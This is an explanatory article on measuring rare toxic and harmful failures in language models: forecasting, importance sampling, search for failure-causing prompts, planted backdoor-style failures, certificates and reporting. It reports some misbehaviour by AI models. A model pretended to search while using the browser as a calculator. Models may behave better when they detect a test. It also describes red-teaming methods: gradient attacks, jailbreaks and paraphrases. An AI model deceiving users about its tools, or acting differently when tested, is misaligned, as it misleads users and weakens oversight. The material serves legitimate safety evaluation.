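| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% |

A tester who sampled one completion from each of 1,000 such prompts would almost certainly see no failure. Yet one prompt in 100,000 is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers chose the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls along a similar curve as developers use more computation. They compare drawing more prompts to using more computation to search for failures. The analogy may not hold for every behaviour. On a Gumbel line, the worst prompt's probability of producing a failure always approaches 100% eventually, so the forecast would be too high for a model in which no prompt can produce a failure more than, say, 1% of the time.

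### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main experiments concern dangerous instructions, not toxicity. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers measured the probability that a Claude model would answer a prompt with one particular sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

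The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

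Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage developers to release unsafe models. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve, but that is still often enough that a developer should leave a wide margin. The method's advantage was larger for forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold, where its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the bell curve.

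The probability of one exact sentence is quick to compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same answer. So in a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 completions per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude and were right three times in four about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

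In all these experiments, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source. Real users may ask about subjects that the test left out, and an attacker will adapt to the model's replies. Anthropic never checked a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, because doing so would have required the true answer for millions of prompts.

Very small probabilities of toxicity are also hard to estimate by sampling. If a tester draws 100 completions and none is toxic, the estimated elicitation probability is zero, which has no usable score. The forecast depends on good estimates of these probabilities, and getting them takes many more completions.

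### Importance sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They draw completions from an altered version of the target model that produces harmful text more often, and then correct for the alteration. For a prompt x and k completions o₁ to oₖ from the altered model, the estimate is

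(1/k) Σ h(oᵢ) × P_target(oᵢ | x) / P_altered(oᵢ | x),

where h is 1 for a harmful completion and 0 for any other. The ratio of probabilities is the completion's weight. A completion that the altered model writes 500 times too often gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose the target writes a certain insult with a probability of 0.0002 and the altered model writes it with a probability of 0.1. In 1,000 samples from the altered model, the insult appears about 100 times, with a weight of 0.002 each time. The weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002, the target's true probability. A tester who drew 1,000 samples from the target itself would have an 82% chance of never seeing the insult.

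The estimate is right on average for any altered model that can produce all the harmful completions the target can, but a single run may still be badly wrong. Suppose the target also writes a second insult with probability 0.001, while the altered model writes it with probability only 0.00001. The true total is 0.0012, but 99% of runs with 1,000 samples will miss the second insult and give an estimate of about 0.0002. In the remaining 1%, it appears with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to more than 0.1.

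An ideal altered model would write only harmful completions, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, and one sample would be enough. Building this model requires already knowing that probability, so Angell and colleagues made a range of altered models and used a tenth of their prompts to choose the one closest to the ideal.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer completions. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The ordinary sampling benchmark is weak at that level because it used 10,000 completions per prompt, of which one would be harmful on average. Even ten harmful completions in 10,000 leave a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

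### From 1.6% to 74%

Angell and colleagues also used their ordinary samples to show how much a single completion can hide. They sent 313 openly harmful requests to five assistants. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful completion:

| Model | One greedy completion | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
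| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. The figures in the second column depend heavily on the scorer, because even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 completions per request. If a scorer wrongly flagged one harmless completion in 10,000 at random, those errors alone would mark 63% of the requests as failures. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its completions, but people would need to read Llama's flagged completions to know how many were really toxic.

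The elicitation probability also depended on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests; it refused to reword four others. The paraphrases generally kept the harmful meaning and did not try to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen's probability of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. A typical paraphrase would raise the risk less. Still, a tester who measures one wording precisely may know little about the risk when users word the request differently.

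With estimates for many prompts, a tester can calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts will exceed a threshold. If F is the share of prompts below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if F is 99.9%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the risk in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because most requests had paraphrases in both groups.

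Their scorer judged whether a reply helped with a harmful request, not whether it was toxic, though some of the requests concerned hate. In a second experiment they estimated how often two models flatter users or invent facts in reply to ordinary questions. Neither this study nor Anthropic's measured insults or threats. The mathematics would be the same for toxicity, but someone would have to check whether an altered model writes the same kinds of abuse as the target. Like gradient search, the method requires the target's weights.

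### Rare failures across many prompts

The estimates so far measure how completions vary for a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) vary the prompt instead. They estimate the probability that a random prompt makes the model choose a particular next token under greedy decoding. In their small models, this probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

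Parulekar and Liu used multilevel splitting, which breaks the problem into stages. Suppose one case in ten passes a first level of closeness to the failure, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on. The probability of passing six levels is one in a million, but the tester never has to find anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. At each stage the method discards the cases below the level, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. They applied the method to the model's internal activity instead of the prompts, because earlier methods that searched through prompts often found no failure and estimated the probability as zero.

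Another earlier method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate rare probabilities. Which method was best depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, splitting was more accurate on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimated could be the best. A developer deciding whether to release a model may well prefer that method, but its overestimates may put off one who has to investigate every alarm.

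Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to models they can reach only by sending prompts, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which gives every possible prompt a definite probability. They then select, in stages, prompts whose replies are increasingly extreme. If the method keeps a tenth of the prompts at each of three stages, and 30 of the last 100 prompts produce replies that reach the target level, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate.

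Eshra and colleagues treated very long or repetitive output as the extreme behaviour in their tests. A toxicity score could be used instead, although the method would then pick up the scorer's mistakes, as other searches do. Another obstacle is that the prompts are random strings of tokens, which people don't type. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities should be used to compare models under the same conditions, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

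### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can take representative prompts from its users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI runs the same scorer on real traffic to check the forecast.

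Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as sexual material, and others were misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but those forecasts include a change they made to the method after the model's release.

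The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the tests on difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

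The simulation was no better overall than the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simpler forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviours, but the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Developers most need to know about behaviours whose rates will change substantially, but they can't tell in advance which ones those are.

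The largest forecasting error was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic after release. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test system and the product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since changed.

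According to OpenAI, the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, toxic replies at that rate would occur 500 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so if a new model becomes hostile over several turns, the test leaves out its earlier replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but that may not hold for abuse, which tended to build up over a conversation in the Gopher tests. The sample left out business customers, programmers who use the model through its interface, and conversations with attached files. A chatbot for a company's own customers would need a separate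 simulation.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. This makes them useful for ranking models roughly, but not for claiming a precise rate.

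### Why prompts found by search do not give a rate

The rate of toxic replies in use is an average over everything users send:

deployment rate = Σ u(x) p(x),

where u(x) is the share of real traffic that consists of prompt x and p(x) is its elicitation probability. A search looks for prompts with a high p(x) and ignores u(x), except where a prompt threshold limits it to likely text. If 100 prompts from a search fail 30% of the time, the deployment rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, depending on how often anyone sends prompts like them.

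Even mild selection of prompts distorts the estimated rate. Goethals and colleagues took words from the prompts that most often drew toxic text from OLMo and had another model build new prompts around them. The new prompts drew toxic completions 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original dataset. When they used only the words that seemed to cause the toxicity, the rate was 3.0%. Both sets of new prompts are useful for finding failures, but neither rate estimates how often OLMo ordinarily produces toxic text.

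In principle, importance sampling can correct for the selection by weighting each prompt by u(x)/s(x), where u(x) is the probability that a user sends the prompt and s(x) is the probability that the search proposes it. The tester can get s(x) from a prompt-writing model by freezing the model first, but s(x) has no simple value for a gradient search that keeps improving one prompt. Estimating u(x) is harder, because users almost never repeat a long prompt word for word. If the search never proposes some kinds of prompt, the estimate will omit any toxic completions they produce and so be too low.

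Reweighting whole categories is usually easier. Suppose a search finds that a chatbot is most often abusive in comic writing, which makes up 2% of its traffic. The tester then draws random real prompts from both groups and finds a toxic reply rate of 1 in 500 for comic writing and 1 in 100,000 for everything else. The deployment rate is 0.02 × 0.002 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 20,000. If the tester had drawn half the prompts from each group and not reweighted them, the answer would have been about 1 in 1,000, 20 times too high. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for failures that are too rare for their simulation, in which they take extra samples from risky conversations and correct for this afterwards.

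A single prompt found by a search can also give a minimum for the number of toxic completions, if it is common enough to appear in the logs. If users send the prompt 400 times a day and its elicitation probability is 3%, the chatbot writes about 12 toxic replies a day to that prompt alone.

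## What it means when a search finds nothing

When a search returns no toxic completions, the target model may really have none within the limits of the test. But the search may also have missed them, the failure condition may have excluded them, or the scorer may have judged them clean. They may also occur only in a language, setting or longer conversation that the tester didn't try. Each explanation needs its own check:

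| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| No failure exists | Try every prompt in a small set, or prove a limit mathematically |
| The search method missed it | Plant failures in a copy of the model and count how many the search finds |
| The failure condition excluded it | Loosen one threshold at a time and read what appears |
| The scorer judged it clean | Run the scorer on known abuse, and have people read a random sample of what it passed |
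| The search didn't cover the right language, conversation length or setting | Plant failures there too, and run a new search |

A tester who saves every prompt, completion and score can check the failure condition and the scorer without running the model again. Counting how many candidates each rule rejected helps to check the failure condition. If 900 toxic completions were rejected only because one word in the prompt scored above 0.01 for toxicity, the model did produce toxic text, and the search found nothing because of that limit.

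Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen completions that the scorer passed and find no abuse. Probably less than 1% of the completions it passes are abusive, but 100,000 of them could still include up to 1,000 abusive ones. The readers also need to know the language. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes joint tests in which the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human experts in those languages found errors in them.

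### Testing the search on known failures

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked chatbots with the gradient methods ARCA and GBDA. Each method could choose up to 30 tokens to make the model write a given toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in 67% to 84% of cases on GPT-2, depending on the tokens' position, but in only 6% to 8% on Vicuna, an assistant trained to avoid toxic text. This nearly empty result could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the search was too weak to test it.

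Researchers tested search methods on cases with known solutions. They took openings from Wikipedia, put huge numbers of different token sequences in front of each one and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. Then they picked an output that only about one sequence in a million produced, and used each method to search for a sequence that produced it. ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%, although a few million random guesses would have solved most of the cases.

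These cases were harder than ARCA's original tests because fixed text separated the tokens ARCA could change from the output. The attack on Vicuna had the same constraint, so its low success rate was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. When the researchers instead changed the images given to models that accept both images and text, including one built on Vicuna, every attack succeeded.

Checking whether a search finds known failures can also reveal bugs in its software. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports that mishandling a single blank-space token cut GCG's success rate by 28% on Llama 2. A tester with such a bug would get no error message, and the model would look safer than it is. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices of message format, token filter and number precision.

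The list of normal replies that He and Glass used was a control of this kind. For toxicity in a current model, a tester could plant failures as follows:

1. One person trains copies of the target model to write an insult after certain harmless prompts, such as questions about buses in a particular town. The planted failures should vary in subject, language, rarity and the point in the conversation at which they appear.
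2. The same person adds decoys, which are similar prompts with normal replies. The researchers behind *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used decoys so that a method couldn't pass just by noticing an unusual phrase. They also trained several copies from different random starts, in case one was unusually easy.
3. Someone who doesn't know what was planted runs the complete test, including the failure condition and the scorer. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a language model that knew nothing of the planted behaviours wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers used the same groups on every model.
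4. The tester counts the planted failures found in each language and at each conversation length.

Suppose the search finds 14 of 20 planted failures, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for what an empty search of the real model is then worth:

new odds of a failure = old odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

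Here q₁ is the chance that the search reports a failure in a model that has one, and q₀ is the chance that it reports one in a model that has none. If people confirm every reported failure, q₀ is zero, and a search that finds nothing cuts the odds of a failure to 0.3 times their old value. A tester who started at 50% should now put the chance of a failure at 23%. If nobody checks the reports and q₀ is 0.6, the chance falls only to 43%, so finding nothing gives little reassurance when false alarms are this common.

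Running the search again further lowers the chance of an undetected failure only if the new run can find what the old one missed. The planted failures can also show whether it can. If every run misses the same six, more runs won't help.

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so it is worth adding real failures from earlier versions of the model. Kaur also warns that a model might behave better when it detects a test. The search would then do worse on the real target than on the copies, and an empty result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

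### Longer conversations and other languages

Most standard safety tests use single messages in English. Several studies suggest that these tests miss many failures, though few of those studies measured toxicity. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), researchers gave three assistants the same harmful goals, either in one message or spread over a simulated conversation. All three gave much more harmful replies in the conversations.

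Ordinary users can also encounter failures that appear only after the first reply. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the public WildChat collection for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, for example through flattery or claims to have feelings. They collected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. A test that checked only first replies would have passed all 229. The 26 newer models they tested also gave such replies more often in these later turns than in response to opening messages.

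A control for conversation length could use models deliberately made harmful. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) built such models and ran 116 conversations of 20 turns each. The models' safety scores fell significantly after the second turn, while an ordinary model's scores stayed high.

Safety training is also weaker in some languages than in others. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), malicious prompts are more likely to draw unsafe replies in languages with little training data, and developers collect most of their human preference data in a few major languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also lists prompts that mix languages as a weak point. This evidence comes mainly from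 people trying to cause harm, so it doesn't show how often a harmless question in Tamil draws an insult. Toxicity scorers also tend to be worse in these languages, so a search that finds nothing there is even less reliable.

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) offers a test that a red team could reuse. One speaker in a dialogue makes a hateful remark, and the model has to write the other speaker's reply. The test has English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions, with and without two examples of toxic replies for the model to copy. To test harmless-looking prompts, a red team would replace the hateful remark with an ordinary one written by native speakers, because translated prompts often sound unnatural.

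### No single method is enough

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "no existing method alone can reliably find all model failure modes", and this is still true. Each method tries only some kinds of prompt, and its results don't show what it missed. A tester can learn what it missed only by planting failures, running a different search or sampling real use.

Adding a second search method helps most when it misses different failures from the first. If two methods each find 70% of failures, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent and 30% if they miss the same ones. Two prompt-writing models trained with the same scorer are likely to share more misses than a prompt-writing model and a group of people who know the likely users.

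Jones and colleagues also left three tasks open: searching for failures using only a model's public interface, certifying that a failure is absent, and finding failures that a single prompt and objective can't capture.

Testers can now do the first of these reasonably well. Many prompt-writing models learn from the target's replies alone, and *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to whole conversations, using reinforcement learning to train a prompt-writer called EMBER. With a few thousand queries, such methods succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks where fixed tests found few failures or none. In one task, the prompt-writer had to make the model disown a correct answer. None of the tasks concerned toxicity.

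The fixed tests had also become outdated. Models released within a year of one February 2024 test set made almost no errors on it, but EMBER still found failures in them. A clean result on an old public test may therefore show only that developers have adapted their models to that test.

Public access is less useful for measuring rare failures. Eshra and colleagues estimated small probabilities from replies alone, but their prompts were random strings of tokens, which users don't type. Methods that calculate the probability of a completion, including the formal certificates described below, need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

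Progress has been more mixed on failures that involve more than one prompt or objective. EMBER and investigator agents can work over several turns of a conversation, and the category search by Rahn and colleagues can average over many versions of a question. But the tester still has to describe the failure in advance, and EMBER needs an automatic rule that recognises it accurately. Some failures show up only in comparisons. Suppose a chatbot writes warm birthday poems for people from most towns and slightly mocking ones for people from one town. Each poem might pass by itself, so the tester would need to compare average scores for prompts that differ only in the town.

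### What a certificate guarantees

Two kinds of certificate now exist for language models. A statistical certificate comes from random samples and holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. A formal certificate comes from calculating the model's probabilities and holds with certainty, but only under the exact conditions of the calculation.

Small samples give weak statistical guarantees. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten requests, each with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). For one small Qwen model, the best guarantee was only that it behaved safely at least 79% of the time.

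Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, produce formal certificates by exploring a model's possible completions in order of probability. BEAVER starts with no text. At each step it takes the most probable text it hasn't settled yet. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token. If it is finished, a scorer judges it. At any moment,

toxic probability found ≤ true toxic probability ≤ 1 − clean probability found.

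In the earlier example about a neighbour, "friendly." had a probability of 0.56. Once the scorer has judged it clean, at most 44% of completions can be toxic. If BEAVER has found 90% of the probability to be clean and 2% to be toxic, the true probability of a toxic completion is between 2% and 10%, because the remaining 8% is unexplored.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models for toxicity, using 300 prompts for each. They combined toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, and used Detoxify to judge completions of up to 32 tokens. They counted a prompt as risky if they proved with BEAVER that more than 10% of its completions were toxic, and as safe if they proved that at most 10% were.

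| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average bounds on toxic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 9% to 32% |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 21% to 43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 61% to 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 68% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 76% to 98% |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Randomly sampling completions within the same budget proved far fewer prompts to be risky. It wasted effort on repeated completions, which add nothing to the proof.

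These certificates are much better at proving danger than safety. "Safe" here allows up to one toxic completion in ten, which no chatbot developer would accept. To prove that toxic completions occur less than once in 10,000, BEAVER would have to show that more than 99.99% of the probability belongs to clean completions, but for Qwen3 4B it left 22% unexplored on average. An earlier method, from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), proves only a minimum for the harmful probability, so it can't certify safety.

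BEAVER's proof also depends on the scorer. If Detoxify misses a polite insult, it counts as clean. The proof covers one prompt at a time and assumes sampling at temperature 1, and the computation required grows quickly with the length of the reply. Because Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random, they could also say with 95% confidence that at least 14% of such prompts were risky for Qwen3 4B, but this is a statistical claim rather than a proof.

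Neither kind of certificate rules out the existence of a prompt that makes a model fail. He and Glass checked every prompt for their toy model, but those prompts were only six characters long. For full-size models, the task that Jones and colleagues set is still largely unsolved.

### Zero failures in 3,000 prompts

A random sample with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random, samples one completion of each and finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.0998%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For a sample of n prompts, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

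Many standard test sets are too small to give a limit this low. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no failures on a test of 520 prompts. The same test is better at detecting more common failures, since a model with a 1% failure rate has only a 0.5% chance of producing none.

The limit applies only to prompts from the same source as those tested. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other, but only 0.057 to the real queries. Finding no failures on those sets puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Even a sample from real use may contain very few of the prompts that matter. If 15 of the 3,000 prompts are in Tamil and none of them produces a failure, the failure rate in Tamil could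 still be as high as 18%.

Prompts written from templates also count for less than independent ones. If 3,000 prompts consist of 120 templates with 25 variants each, the variants of one template tend to fail or pass together. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same, and has to take it from an earlier test with failures or assume a high value. The same problem arises when a tester draws several completions of each prompt.

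An imperfect scorer raises the limit too. If it catches 90% of toxic completions, the 0.1% becomes 0.11%.

This formula doesn't apply to a search that tries 100,000 prompts, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur counts an entire search campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To repeat the trial, the tester has to start again with a different random seed or a different person, and share nothing between the runs.

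### How many kinds of failure are still missing

If two methods have each found some kinds of failure, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many kinds both have missed. Suppose a gradient search finds 40 kinds of failure, human testers find 30, and 12 kinds are on both lists. The gradient search found 12 of the testers' 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which would leave 42 undiscovered.

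Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have long used it to estimate the number of faults left after an inspection. A version by Chapman corrects a bias in small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each method found and m is the number both found. Here it gives 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

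The estimate assumes that finding a failure with one method doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. This assumption is wrong if neither method can find certain kinds of failure, and the estimate is then too low. If the model has another 60 kinds of failure in languages that neither method tried, the two lists stay the same and the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 160. Methods also tend to find the same easy failures, which increases the overlap between the lists and lowers the estimate further.

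The estimate can also be too high if each method tends to find different kinds of failure. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) searched for links between mathematical results by label and by name. Authors usually cite a result in only one of these ways, so the overlap was small and the estimated total was too high. The same could happen with a gradient search that returns only gibberish and people who write only normal sentences. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind of failure, so the same people should sort both lists without knowing which method found what.

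A count of kinds doesn't show how much they matter to users, since 42 rare kinds of failure may affect fewer people than one common kind. It is more useful to estimate the probability that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is s/n, where n is the number of random cases and s is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

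We can see why by setting aside one of the n cases at random. Its kind is missing from the other cases only if it occurs exactly once among the n, which has probability s/n. This is the chance of finding a new kind after n − 1 cases. The chance after n cases is slightly lower, so on average the estimate is a little too high.

Suppose a developer reads 50,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 40 toxic replies. The replies are of 15 kinds, and six of those kinds occur only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of toxic reply is about 6/50,000, or 1 in 8,300. About 6/40, or 15%, of all toxic replies will be of a kind the developer hasn't seen.

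*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends this estimate for deciding when to release software. The paper calls it an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of runs. If a sample contains no failures, the estimate is zero, while the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.1% after 3,000 prompts. A cautious developer should add a margin for sampling error to the estimate.

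The cases must also be drawn at random from actual use, and a search doesn't draw them that way. The prompt-writer that kept returning to the word "invisible" would find few kinds exactly once, so its estimate would be close to zero. A search rewarded for novelty might find every kind exactly once, giving an estimate of 100%. Both estimates depend on how the search works rather than on what users will encounter. A bug list that records each bug only once has the same problem.

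Public collections of real chats come closer to random draws. In *ShareChat* (2025), between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic reply, depending on the scorer. But people chose which chats to share, and they may have chosen the shocking or funny ones. Good-Turing also works for repeated completions of one prompt, which are random draws. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), after a model answered the same question 15 times, the answers it hadn't given still had a total probability of 21%.

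### When to stop

Before the search begins, the tester should write down the highest acceptable failure rate, the languages, conversation lengths and settings to cover, and the budget. It is then reasonable to stop when all three of these conditions hold:

- The search finds nearly all the planted failures in every language and at every conversation length on the list. Finding all of 29 gives 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of failures like them.
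- At least two different methods have used the last quarter of their budgets without finding a new kind of failure that people confirm.
- A fresh random sample of realistic prompts contains no failures and is large enough for the acceptable rate. A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000.

If the budget runs out first, the tester should report which condition the search didn't meet. If the failure rate is so low that no practical sample is large enough, the tester can use the rare-event estimators, which require extra assumptions, or report that the test is inconclusive.

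If the random sample contains a failure, the developer repairs the model and the tester draws new prompts. Repeating the test makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model whose true failure rate stays at 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a single 3,000-prompt test, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. With about 4,600 prompts per round, the five-round chance falls to 5%.

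The sample may need to be even larger if a mistake would be very harmful. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, and who regards releasing a model with the higher rate as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need about 9,200 prompts with no failures before approving the release.

### What to report

Developers rarely publish enough for a reader to judge a search. In nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact numbers can be misleading. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per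 response.

The checklist below combines Kaur's reporting template with questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up after reviewing earlier exercises, and adds points specific to toxicity.

| Subject | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns the existence of a failure, a rate or the absence of failures |
| System | Exact model version, standing instructions, filters, decoding settings and dates |
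| Failure condition | Both thresholds, and how many candidates each rule rejected |
| Scorer | Version, cutoff, error rates by language, and how many completions people read |
| Search | Every method, its access to the model, its budget, the number of separate runs and any instructions to testers |
| People | Who searched and judged, their languages and backgrounds, and who paid them |
| Coverage | Languages, conversation lengths and settings tried, and the important ones left out |
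| Positive control | How many failures someone planted or already knew, how many the search found, and whether the searchers knew about them |
| Findings | Kinds of failure found by each method, the overlap, and how often each failure recurs |
| Random sample | Source of the prompts, number of prompts and completions, number of failures, and the upper limit on the rate |
| Stopping | The rule, when the tester fixed it, and how many rounds of repair and retesting followed |
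| Withheld details | What the tester left out, why, and who can see it |
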